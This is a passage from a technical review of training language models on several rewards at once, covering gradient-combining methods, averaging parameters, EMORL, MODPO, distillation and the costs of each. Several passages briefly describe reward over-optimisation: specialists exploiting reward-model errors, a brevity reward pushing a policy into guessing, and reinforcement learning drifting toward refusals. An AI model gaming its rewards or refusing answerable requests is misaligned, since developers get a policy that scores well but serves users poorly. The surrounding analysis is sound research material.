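Verma tried four versions of separate normalisation on his search agent, and none did better than his gated reward. He concludes that separate normalisation dilutes the correctness signal, because correctness becomes one of five rewards on the same scale. This is plausible and fits the collapse into guessing. But one version ran out of memory at about step 213 and another stopped at about step 250, so the runs are weak evidence of how separate normalisation performs when everything else works.

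### When the gradients conflict

All these methods adjust rewards or advantages. Another approach adjusts the gradients, the directions of parameter change that would raise each objective fastest. Two objectives conflict if following the gradient of one lowers the other.

Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient is $(3,0)$ for helpfulness and $(-1,1)$ for safety. A small step in direction $d$ changes each objective in proportion to the dot product of $d$ with that objective's gradient.

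| Method | Direction | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (2, 1) | 6.00 | −1.00 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.18, 0.71) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gradient-adaptive optimisation | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.44 | 0.21 |

In principle, an equally weighted sum of rewards adds their gradients, and here that makes the model less safe. Multiple-gradient descent uses the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. If that vector isn't zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective, and improves them all equally when every gradient has positive weight. If the vector is zero, no small step can improve every objective at once.

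Equal progress is a drawback when one objective has nearly reached its peak. Its very small gradient then dominates the average and holds back the other objectives. The gradient-adaptive method of Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore rescales the gradients before finding the shortest average. Its basic form gives them all the same length. Objectives whose original gradients were larger then improve faster, as helpfulness does in the example.

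On one dataset, the adaptive method scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, while ordinary multiple-gradient descent scored 7.34 and 5.94. On a second dataset, the adaptive method scored 12.56 and 9.82, against 10.90 and 8.22. But its helpfulness score there was also higher than the 9.44 scored by the policy trained only for helpfulness. A policy trained for a single goal should normally set the upper limit for that goal, so the single-goal run may have been poorly tuned or have over-optimised. The main results also include no measure of spread across seeds.

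Storing a full gradient for every objective takes a lot of memory, so Li, Zhang and colleagues calculated the weight of each objective from the gradients of the network's last layer alone. The mathematical guarantee that every objective improves assumes full gradients, and gradients estimated from a sample of responses are also noisy, so the guarantee does not strictly hold in practice.

### The case for a plain sum

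Research on multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks, gives a reason to doubt that complicated methods are worth using. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared specialised optimisers with minimising the sum of the tasks' losses. Once they added the usual regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training, the plain sum matched or beat the specialised methods on popular supervised and reinforcement-learning problems. They suggest that many of those methods work partly as regularisers, which would explain why they outperform a poorly regularised baseline. Most also need a separate gradient for each task, which takes more memory and time.

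The two-parameter example supports part of this argument, because a sum with twice as much weight on safety would move the model in direction $(1,2)$ and improve both objectives without a special optimiser. The question is how much a gradient method gains over well-chosen fixed weights by recalculating the weights at every step.

A newer test on language models found little difference. He and colleagues compared plain sums with gradient-based weights on the tool-calling task, under both GRPO and GDPO:

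| Model and algorithm | Plain sum | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 32.6% | 33.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 33.8% | 33.9% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 35.6% | 36.4% |

Gradient-based weights helped slightly in three cases and hurt in one. The figures average four evaluations rather than several training runs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

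The success of plain sums in multi-task learning is consistent with the experiments in which adding a brevity reward destroyed accuracy. Kurin and colleagues asked how best to optimise several tasks that all matter. In the brevity experiments, the added reward made the sum higher for a guessing policy than for a more accurate one, so a better optimiser would only have reached the guessing policy sooner.

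Gradient methods probably wouldn't have fixed that policy either. It already gave a short answer every time, so returning to long reasoning would have lowered its brevity score. A method that accepts only steps that improve both rewards could not have restored that reasoning.

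## Is it better to train separate policies and combine them?

Training separate policies has clear practical advantages, but few published experiments show that it produces a better final policy than training on all the rewards together. A weighted sum of rewards fixes the trade-off before training starts, so if users then find the assistant too cautious, the developer has to change the weights and train again. With separate policies for helpfulness and safety, the developer can choose the balance afterwards, and the two goals can't interfere with each other during training. The goals still have to be combined at some point, and the methods differ mainly in when and how they do this.

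### Averaging the parameters

The simplest method averages the networks themselves. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one copy of the same starting model on each reward. If the resulting policies have parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, the merged policy has parameters

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad\lambda_i\ge0,\quad\sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

If the helpful and safe policies are weighted equally, each parameter of the merged network is the average of its values in the two. The developer can try many values of $\lambda$ on held-out prompts without more training, and the merged policy takes no more compute to run than either original policy.

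It isn't obvious that this should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the midpoint between two good networks could be useless. Averaging relies on a condition called linear mode connectivity, which requires that, for every reward $R_k$ and every choice of weights,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ge\sum_i\lambda_iR_k(\theta_i)$$

The condition is that the merged policy scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the separate policies' scores. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often meet it because their parameters stay close together, whereas networks trained from scratch do not. The evidence is mostly experimental, and *Self-Soupervision* (2026) still describes the known cases as few, though they include fine-tuning on different rewards.

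The condition is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Mistral-7B policies, one only for helpfulness and one only for safety. An equal average of the two policies that met the condition would be guaranteed scores of only 1.16 for helpfulness and 0.64 for harmlessness. The model scored 2.33 and 1.78 before this training, so the merged policy could meet the condition and still be worse than the starting model on both measures.

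A developer wants the merged policies to lie on the Pareto front, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, with helpfulness equal to $-x^2-4y^2$ and safety equal to $-4(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2$. The most helpful policy is at $(0,0)$ and the safest at $(1,1)$. Their average, $(0.5,0.5)$, scores −1.25 on both rewards, above the −2.5 that the condition requires. But training on the equally weighted sum leads to $(0.8,0.2)$, which scores −0.8 on both. Helpfulness depends mostly on $y$ and safety mostly on $x$, so joint training can set each parameter to suit the reward it affects most, whereas averaging moves both parameters together. For quadratic rewards of this kind, Rame and colleagues prove that the loss from averaging is bounded, though it need not be zero.

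In their main language experiments, averaging and weighted sums performed about equally well. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO to summarise text, using one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They then measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for weighted sums. Averaging needed only two training runs to produce its whole front, while weighted sums needed a run for each set of reward weights.

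Averaging also did better than weighted sums in image generation, but slightly worse in teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. In one experiment with an assistant, the researchers merged policies trained on four different reward models, but all four measured whether an answer was adequate, so the experiment was closer to building an ensemble than to resolving a conflict between goals.

### Combining models as they write

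Averaging did much less well when Kong and colleagues tried it on their counselling model. Their alternative, EMORL, keeps the three single-objective policies separate and combines them each time they produce a word. Each policy reads the text so far and computes a hidden state, the list of numbers from which the network's final layer works out the probability of each possible next token. EMORL adds the three hidden states together,

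$$f=\alpha f_{\text{reflection}}+\beta f_{\text{empathy}}+\gamma f_{\text{fluency}}$$

and passes the result to the final layer, which supplies the next token. The three weights lie between 0 and 1 and needn't add up to 1. To find them, the researchers tried three values of each weight, 27 combinations in all, then repeated the search in the most promising region. Five rounds took 135 evaluations, compared with 32,768 for a full grid of the same precision.

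The first four columns of figures are automatic scores on one test set. The last column is the average of two mental health experts' ratings of all three qualities over both test sets.

| Method | Reflection | Empathy | Fluency | Average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Equally weighted sum of rewards | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
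| Averaged parameters | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| EMORL | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

Averaging the parameters left the policy less fluent than before training. On the automatic scores, EMORL avoided this loss of fluency but still did worse than the plain sum, though the experts rated the two about equally. Adding up the policies' scores for each possible next token, instead of their hidden states, worked worst, with a best average of 0.59.

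The search gave average weights of 0.94 to the reflection policy, 0.59 to empathy and 0.09 to fluency, because a larger share for the fluency policy lowered the other scores. This suggests why merging was difficult, and it means that EMORL made little use of one of its three specialists. Kong and colleagues also report that EMORL's training time varied less than that of joint training, though they count only the longest of the three training runs plus the search for weights. EMORL also has to run all three policies to generate each reply.

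### Merging during training

Separate policies drift further apart the longer they train, so another option is to merge them repeatedly. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) train one policy per reward for $m$ steps, average the parameters, and start the next $m$ steps from the average.

The weighted sum and Rewarded Soups are the two extremes of this method. If the developer merges only once, at the end of training, the result is Rewarded Soups. If the developer merges after every step, each policy takes a single step from the same parameters $\rho$, and averaging gives

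$$\sum_iw_i\big(\rho-\eta\nabla L_i(\rho)\big)=\rho-\eta\sum_iw_i\nabla L_i(\rho)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss for reward $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $\eta$ the step size. The right-hand side is an ordinary gradient step on the weighted sum. Values of $m$ in between let each policy specialise for a while without going too far from the others.

Ghari and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with three equally important rewards. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 160 steps and merged every 40 steps. The table gives average scores, and each column uses a different scale. For the molecule and DNA tasks, the averages cover only the outputs on each method's own Pareto front.

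| Method | Summaries | Molecules | DNA sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.453 | 1.291 | 0.567 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.473 | 1.306 | 0.567 |
| Repeated merging | 0.485 | 1.402 | 0.593 |
| Desired scores in the prompt | 0.452 | 0.677 | 0.584 |

Repeated merging came first in every column, although its molecules had the least even scores across the three properties. The lead in summarisation is small, and the comparison slightly favoured the merging methods because the researchers tried seven sets of merging weights for each and kept the policy with the highest average reward, while the weighted sum used equal weights. The reward models used in training also supplied most of the final score for summaries, so a policy that had learned to exploit them would have scored well. The tables do not show how much results varied across repeated runs.

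They prove a bound on the distance from the best policy, and the bound is tighter when the objectives have similar solutions and when the starting model is already good. Their theory doesn't settle how often to merge, because the effect of $m$ depends on quantities that a developer wouldn't know in advance. The proof also assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters (shaped like a single bowl), which is not true of language models.

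### Putting the trade-off in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context, in the last row of that table, trains only one policy. Developers add the reward scores of each training response to its prompt, then fine-tune the model to reproduce the response. The model learns, for instance, what kind of answer goes with a helpfulness score of 3 and a safety score of 1. A user can then choose a different trade-off by changing the scores in the prompt, without averaging or retraining.

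Rewards-in-Context uses supervised fine-tuning, so the policy doesn't try out new responses and learn from their scores. Ghari and colleagues think that explains its poor result for molecules, where the labelled examples were unlike the pretraining data. For DNA the two kinds of data were similar, and Rewards-in-Context beat both the weighted sum and Rewarded Soups. The researchers caution that the ranking depends on such conditions. In principle, reinforcement learning can use the same idea by putting the weights in the prompt and scoring each response with them. A single network then has to learn every trade-off, so the objectives can interfere again.

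### A classification loss with a margin

Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO) keeps the weighted sum but does not use reinforcement learning. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extend DPO, which fits a policy directly to human comparisons. With two objectives, they first train a policy for safety with DPO and treat its implicit reward as a safety score $s$. They then train a second policy on comparisons of helpfulness, using $s$ to restrain it.

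Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on safety. The same derivation as for DPO, with the weighted reward in place of a single one and $\beta$ as the coefficient of the KL penalty, gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\beta\Delta-(1-w)\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big)\Big]\right),\qquad\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

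Here $y_w$ is the response that labellers found more helpful, and $\Delta$ measures how far training has shifted the odds towards it. The term with $s$ is the margin, which disappears when $w=1$, leaving ordinary DPO.

In the earlier tax example, recommending evasion scored 3 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, and suggesting a move abroad scored 1 on both. Labellers who judge only helpfulness prefer evasion by two points. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO on those comparisons would settle at $\Delta=20$, which makes evasion far more likely relative to moving abroad. With MODPO and equal weights, the bracketed expression divided by $w$ becomes $0.2\Delta+3$, which must equal 2 to match the labellers' choices, so $\Delta=-5$. Training then makes evasion about 150 times less likely relative to moving abroad, even though the labellers compared the answers only on helpfulness.

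In theory, MODPO has the same ideal policy as RLHF on the weighted sum, so it has the same limitations, including the need to train again for each new set of weights. Zhou and colleagues compared the two on a 7-billion-parameter model with six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. They used existing reward and cost models to label the data and to judge the results, much as Gao and colleagues used a gold model. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as RLHF's. MODPO tended to be better on helpfulness and RLHF slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because reinforcement learning easily leads a model to refuse to answer, which is safe.

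When trained on real human labels and judged by GPT models, MODPO produced the better Pareto front in under a third of the computing time per policy. It also did better at answering questions from documents, but the reward models used in training also graded those answers.

The same experiments are a harder test of averaging than the pairing of completeness and factual accuracy. Averaging the parameters of two DPO policies, one trained for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, gave consistently worse results than MODPO, as did training on both sets of comparisons at once.

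Zhou and colleagues claim that MODPO is more stable than RLHF, but their evidence is indirect. They show that MODPO's accuracy on the training comparisons rises much as DPO's does, and they rely on DPO's reputation for stability. This supports only the narrower claim that adding a margin doesn't disrupt DPO. To compare MODPO with RLHF directly, one would train with each method on several random seeds and measure how much the results vary.

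Stable training also doesn't rule out over-optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO itself. We can't tell from the MODPO experiments whether the same thing happened there, because the researchers tested each policy every tenth of a pass through the data but plotted only results that lay on a front. Any later decline would be missing from the plots.

### Specialists and a shared student

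Developers of large models mostly combine specialists by distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that *DeepSeek-V4* used more than ten teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven.

Xiaomi gives one of the fuller accounts in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*. Its developers first fine-tuned a general model on good responses, then trained specialists with reinforcement learning for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. During distillation, the advantage of token $t$ in the student's response $y$ is

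$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\alpha A_{\text{reward}}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the response up to that point. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.4, the first term is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the term is −1.39. The student gets a separate correction for every token, while an ordinary reward gives one score for a whole response. The second term is the usual advantage from a reward, as in GRPO, with $\alpha$ setting its influence.

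Developers disagree about whether to keep the reward term during distillation. Motif 3's developers switched rewards off, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* also describes matching the teachers as the entire objective. Without a reward, training does not directly push the student to become better than its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) gives this as the reason Xiaomi's later model, MiMo-V2.5, kept the reward term. But keeping it exposes the student to the reward's errors again.

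Distillation also works less well if a specialist has moved too far from the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures how often the two models favour the same next tokens, and notes that the specialist's guidance is harder to use when they seldom do. One remedy is to average the specialists' parameters and use the averaged model as the student, as *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) does with five specialists in images and text.

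### How much survives the merge

Xiaomi's report claims that distillation preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. Its own results are good but more mixed. The student matched or beat the best teacher on 8 of 12 tests and fell short on 4. Five of the tests show the range:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
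| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

In web research, the student closed only about a third of the gap to its teacher. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation, so the merge made the student worse at writing. None of the 12 tests measures safety, although one specialist was trained for it.

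These figures compare the student with its teachers. To show that separate training is better, a developer would also need to train the same model on all the rewards at once with a similar amount of compute. Xiaomi cites results in mathematics and programming as evidence that its method compares well with traditional post-training, but those subjects have separate prompts, so their objectives are less likely to conflict.

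*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) includes a mixed-reward run that compares methods on four reasoning tasks, with equal numbers of prompts from each, for 300 updates. Distillation from four specialists quickly brought the student close to the specialists' average score of 44.7, then stopped helping. Reinforcement learning on all four tasks together improved the student more slowly but reached 47.7.

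A hybrid method reached 58.8. It trains on the tasks' own rewards but strengthens the part of each update that points in the direction the specialist had changed. The specialists therefore guide the student's improvement without the student having to imitate them fully. The setting favours joint training more than the industrial pipelines do, because the specialists were weaker models than the student. The results still show that distillation can bring quick gains and then limit a capable student's further improvement.

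An image experiment comes closer to training one policy per reward. In *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026), four teachers each specialise in a different score, such as legible text or human preference. A student that learned from all four beat one that learned from the original model on all six measures, including two that no teacher had trained on. The teachers still beat the student on several of the scores they specialised in.

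### Over-optimised specialists

Training a separate policy on each reward does not correct the rewards' errors. Each specialist can still over-optimise its own reward, and it has no second reward to restrain it. The very harmful Mistral-7B policy trained only for helpfulness is an extreme case. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that policies can hack their rewards, but suggest that averaging may reduce the effect of a badly designed one. That seems plausible if the specialists exploit different errors, but, as with an ensemble, averaging can't remove a bias that all the rewards share.

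Distillation can pass on the same faults. A teacher that has learned to pad its answers gives padding a high probability, and the student learns to match it. If the developer leaves out the reward term, the student at least does not optimise the flawed score directly.

One advantage of separate runs is that the developer can stop each specialist at its own peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for separating its two experts, which is that the developers could train and evaluate them independently before merging them. But Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best levels of two rewards together differed from the best levels of each alone, so specialists stopped at their own peaks won't necessarily combine into the best policy.

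Beam's two experts also show that separation tends to stop at objectives that apply to the same request, such as helpfulness and safety. One expert handles reasoning and agentic tasks, and the other handles helpfulness, safety and conversation. It is easy enough to send a coding problem to the first expert and the tax question to the second, but developers still have to settle how much help the second should give with the tax question when they train it.

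## What does each approach cost to build and run?

Scoring responses with a second reward usually adds little to the cost of a training run. The larger expenses are the labels for each reward and the extra runs needed to choose weights or limits. Training separate policies can avoid some of those runs, but this mainly helps a developer who wants to try many trade-offs.

### Labels

Each additional reward needs its own labels, unless a rule can compute it. HelpSteer2, the dataset Zhang and colleagues used for human ratings, has five ratings per response, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so its 20,000 samples contain about 100,000 ratings.

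Paunova estimates that labels for separate attributes cost two to three times as much as overall preferences, but cites no data. A simple calculation shows when that would be right. If a labeller takes $R$ minutes to read the responses and $J$ minutes to answer each question, asking five questions instead of one multiplies the time by

$$\frac{R+5J}{R+J}$$

The ratio is 3 if reading takes as long as answering one question, and 2 if reading takes three times as long. Extra questions are therefore relatively cheap when responses are long. The formula leaves out quality control, which can be expensive. HelpSteer2, for example, used several layers of human oversight.

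Ratings from language models are easier to collect in large numbers than human ratings. UltraFeedback contains 240,000 responses rated by GPT models, 12 times as many as the human-rated HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues argue for human ratings partly because a 2-billion-parameter reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 55.8 on RewardBench, compared with 50.6 for one trained on UltraFeedback. But among their 7-billion-parameter models, the one trained on UltraFeedback scored higher, at 76.3 compared with 66.0.

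Ordinary comparisons can also make up for scarce ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model jointly on 20,000 rated responses and 80,000 comparisons. Its attribute scores matched ArmoRM's result on RewardBench, although ArmoRM was trained on nearly 16 times as much data in total. The two models had different starting points, so joint training may not explain all of the difference in data.

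Separate labels may also be more reliable, since Safe RLHF's labellers agreed with one another more often on them than on overall preferences.

### Reward models and memory

Training a reward model takes a modest amount of compute and happens only once. Zhang and colleagues report that training on 40,000 samples took about 16 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). During reinforcement learning, the reward model also takes up memory alongside the policy.

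The figures below are calculated, not measured, and assume that each trained parameter takes 16 bytes, a common figure for training with the Adam optimiser. Two bytes hold the parameter, two hold its gradient, and twelve hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages. A frozen parameter takes two bytes.

An 8-billion-parameter policy then needs 128 GB, and a frozen reference model of the same size needs 16 GB. One 8-billion-parameter reward model brings the total for GRPO to 160 GB. A second adds another 16 GB, or 10%. PPO also trains a value network. If that network is as large as the policy, the total with one reward model is 288 GB, and a second reward model adds under 6%.

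| Setup | With one reward model | Added by a second |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, all networks 8 billion parameters | 160 GB | 10% |
| PPO, all networks 8 billion parameters | 288 GB | 5.6% |
| PPO, InstructGPT's largest policy with smaller reward and value networks | 3,258 GB | 0.4% |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter networks, training small adapters only | 33 GB | 48% |

All these totals leave out activations, the intermediate results a network stores as it runs. Including them would usually make the second reward model a smaller share of the total.

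The last row shows that a second reward model adds substantially to memory use when the policy is trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original network and trains small added matrices, called adapters, which the calculation assumes have 1% as many parameters as the network. The frozen network can also serve as the reference model when the adapters are switched off. The policy therefore takes so little memory that each full-sized reward model is a large part of the total.

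Developers can avoid this by using one network to produce several scores. A 7-billion-parameter model such as Mistral-7B represents a response with 4,096 numbers, so output layers for five attributes add only about 20,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues' joint model produces all its scores in one pass through the network, while separate comparison and attribute models need one pass each.

A small reward model is another option. In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used RoBERTa-base, a model with about 125 million parameters, to score politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 0.25 GB. With LoRA, they could train a 14-billion-parameter policy on a single GPU. But they used the same reward model to evaluate the finished policies, so the results don't establish that such a small model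 scores responses well enough.

Training separate policies at the same time takes more memory than one joint run. Three GRPO runs, each with one 8-billion-parameter reward model, need 480 GB in total, while one joint run with three reward models needs 192 GB. Training the specialists one after another needs only 160 GB at a time, but takes longer. Adapters also reduce memory use. Kong and colleagues load the original model once and add a small adapter for each objective.

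### Scoring time

Additional reward models also take computing time. A common approximation is that a network performs two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. If every network in a GRPO run is the same size, each token requires two operations per parameter for generating it, two for the reference model, two for the reward model and six for training, or 12 in total. A second reward model raises the total to 14, an increase of about 17%.

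Wall-clock time should increase less, because the policy has to write a response one token at a time, while a reward model can process all the tokens of the finished response in parallel. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers an open library for training language models, says that generation is often the main bottleneck.

Kong and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Dividing their training times by the number of examples gives 0.31 to 0.34 seconds per example with one reward and 0.26 seconds with three. The runs with three rewards took longer overall because they needed more examples to converge. Runs with adaptive weights also took about 0.26 seconds per example, so adjusting the weights added almost no time. However, the scorers were small, and the comparison would be misleading if the code computed all three scores in every run.

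### Judge calls

A judge model can be much more expensive than a reward model because it reads instructions and writes a verdict. Suppose each training step uses 512 prompts with eight responses each, and each response is checked against ten criteria. That makes 4,096 responses and 40,960 verdicts per step. The developer can request each verdict in a separate call, or all ten verdicts on a response in one call.

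| | One criterion per call | Ten criteria per call |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per step | 40,960 | 4,096 |
| Calls over 500 steps | 20.5 million | 2.0 million |
| Input per step | 43 million tokens | 6.1 million tokens |
| Time per step at 100 calls a second | 410 seconds | 41 seconds |

These figures are also calculated. The input figures assume 1,000 tokens for each prompt and response together, and 50 for each criterion. Calling the judge separately for each criterion sends the same prompt and response ten times, which accounts for most of the difference. Some services charge less for repeated text, which would narrow the price gap. The timings assume the same rate for both kinds of call, although a call with ten verdicts would take longer to answer.

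Batching can also affect accuracy, since a judge may check ten criteria less carefully than one. A developer could test this by judging a few hundred responses both ways and comparing the verdicts with a stronger judge's. In the clinical experiments, a single overall verdict on the whole list worked as well as verdicts on carefully rewritten groups of criteria, so more verdicts don't always produce a better policy.

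A cheaper judge may not be worth the savings, because the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments gave so much undeserved credit. A panel of three stronger judges would triple the number of calls, so it is more practical for checking occasional checkpoints of the policy than for scoring every response.

Open libraries help manage the wait for rewards. The library verl spreads reward computation across workers on all the machines in a training run. According to *Reward Loop*, a guide to verl's reward code, developers can also run slow checks, such as verifying mathematical answers, in a separate process, and limit the number of simultaneous calls when an outside service restricts them.

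### Tuning runs

The number of possible weightings grows quickly with the number of objectives. Suppose the weights on $n$ rewards must add up to 1, and a developer tries every combination in steps of $1/m$. The number of combinations is

$$\binom{m+n-1}{n-1}$$

With steps of one quarter, $m$ is 4:

| Objectives | Possible weightings | Weightings that use every objective | Runs to train one specialist per objective |
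|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 70 | 0 | 5 |

If a developer weights five rewards in steps of one quarter, with the weights summing to one, there are 70 possible weightings to train policies on. None of them uses all five rewards, because at most four can have a weight above zero. Steps of one eighth would give 495 weightings, of which 35 use all five. The developer could instead train five specialists, one for each reward, and average their parameters to produce a policy for any of these weightings. This would take only five training runs, but each merged policy would still need testing.

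Zhou and colleagues measured the cost of training a single policy on two objectives:

| Task | RLHF with a weighted sum | MODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 13.8 GPU-hours | 4.0 GPU-hours |
| Answering questions from documents | 34.0 GPU-hours | 9.4 GPU-hours |

At these rates, training models for all six weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness would take about 83 GPU-hours in total with RLHF and 24 with MODPO. The MODPO figure excludes the time needed to train its reward models, which a developer can train once and reuse for every weighting.

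Training separate policies can take more computing time than training one policy jointly. Kong and colleagues report 6,573 seconds for EMORL and 5,968 for joint training with equal weights, but the EMORL figure includes only the longest of the three specialist runs. Subtracting that run leaves about 2,400 seconds for the weight search. All three specialist runs plus the search would take about 10,400 seconds of computing time, 75% more than the joint run.

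EMORL would become cheaper than joint training if the developer wanted three or more versions of the assistant, assuming each new trade-off needs another full search with EMORL or another full run with joint training. This cost comparison doesn't account for EMORL's automatic scores, which were lower than those of joint training.

Few developers need to map every trade-off, and many will try only a few sensible weightings. With constraints, developers search for thresholds instead of weights, and Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs for each search. Their single-run alternative avoids some of those runs but still requires measurements of real quality. A gate requires the developer to choose a primary reward. If the system's purpose doesn't settle that choice, the developer can train briefly on each reward first.

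Training on one reward also involves tuning, since the developer has to choose a KL penalty and when to stop. Joint reward modelling adds another setting, the weight on the attribute ratings relative to the comparisons, but the results seem fairly insensitive to it. Zhang and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The overall score was slightly worse than an ordinary reward model's only at 10, and the attribute scores were slightly worse than a separately trained model's only at 0.01.

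### Code

Adding up rewards takes very little programming. In TRL, developers give the training code a list of reward functions. In Hugging Face's example, the list contains one function for accuracy and another for format. Adding a third reward would mean writing another function and putting its name in the list. Mintlify's *GRPO Trainer*, an unofficial copy of TRL's documentation, explains that a function can return no value when its reward doesn't apply to a prompt, and the trainer then leaves that reward out of the sum. A developer could therefore score mathematics and safety prompts with different rewards in one run.

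In verl, developers can write their own reward manager, the code that computes the reward for each response, and select it by name in the settings. A gate is easy to implement this way, because the code only has to multiply the component rewards instead of adding them.

Separate normalisation takes a little more work, because the code that computes advantages must receive every component reward, not just the total. Liu and colleagues describe GDPO as a drop-in replacement for GRPO in verl and TRL that needs only minor changes. NVIDIA added GDPO to its NeMo-RL library on 12 March 2026. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, developers choose between GRPO, GDPO and Reinforce++ by changing a setting. When NVIDIA announced GDPO support, it was still working on compatibility with NeMo Gym, its library of training environments, so developers with complicated environments might have needed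 to do extra work.

Constraints require larger changes. The training code must track each reward's average, update the multipliers and save them with the policy so an interrupted run can resume correctly. The developer also needs rewards whose thresholds have a stable meaning, as zero does for Safe RLHF's cost model.

With several policies, the training code for each can stay simple, but a developer also has to schedule the runs, store and test each policy, and write the code that combines them. Averaging their parameters takes only a few lines of code if the networks have the same structure. Distillation needs another training stage.

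### Replacing one part

Separate rewards can make later changes cheaper. If an assistant trained on one overall preference score is too cautious, the developer may need to collect new comparisons under different instructions. With separate rewards, the developer can change the weight given to each reward and retrain the policy without relabelling any data.

A developer can also replace a faulty safety model and keep the helpfulness model and its labels. The policy still needs retraining, and the old weights or thresholds may not suit the new safety model, particularly if its scores have a different scale.

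Sharing a network between rewards reduces this independence. Retraining the whole network to improve its safety score can also change its helpfulness score. A frozen network like ArmoRM's avoids this, but it may not contain the information needed to score a new attribute.

Averaging saves more work when a developer maintains several versions of a policy. If a new safety reward affects 15 jointly trained policies, all 15 need another training run. With averaging, the developer retrains only the safety specialist and merges again. MODPO saves less, because its safety score enters the loss of every policy that gives safety any weight.

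### Finding out what went wrong

Separate scores also make failures easier to diagnose. TRL records the average of each reward function and of the total, the spread of rewards within each group, response length and KL divergence. Storing these numbers adds almost no overhead once they are computed. In the tool-calling experiments by Liu and colleagues, plots of the separate rewards showed that one method never learned the required format. A plot of the total alone would have shown some improvement but not what had failed.

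Developers can use attribute scores this way even if they train on one overall reward. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model and scored its responses with the attribute head of their joint model. Scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. These changes may explain why the gold reward model also rated the responses poorly. When they trained a policy against the joint model's overall score, all five attributes improved. This result is less independent because the same network supplied both the training reward and the attribute scores.

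Attribute scores are more useful when averaged over many responses than when used to judge a single one. Zhang and colleagues tested an attribute model on pairs of responses written in the same style, which should have had similar complexity. The predicted difference in complexity averaged only 0.17 on their normalised scale, but its standard deviation was about 1.1. If the errors are mostly independent, averaging over a thousand responses could still reveal a trend that would not be visible in a handful.

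NVIDIA's *Multi Reward Verification* recommends several rewards for independent objectives, because a single number would not show which objective had failed. It recommends a single reward when one pass-or-fail result captures everything the developer cares about, and advises against adding components that nobody will use.
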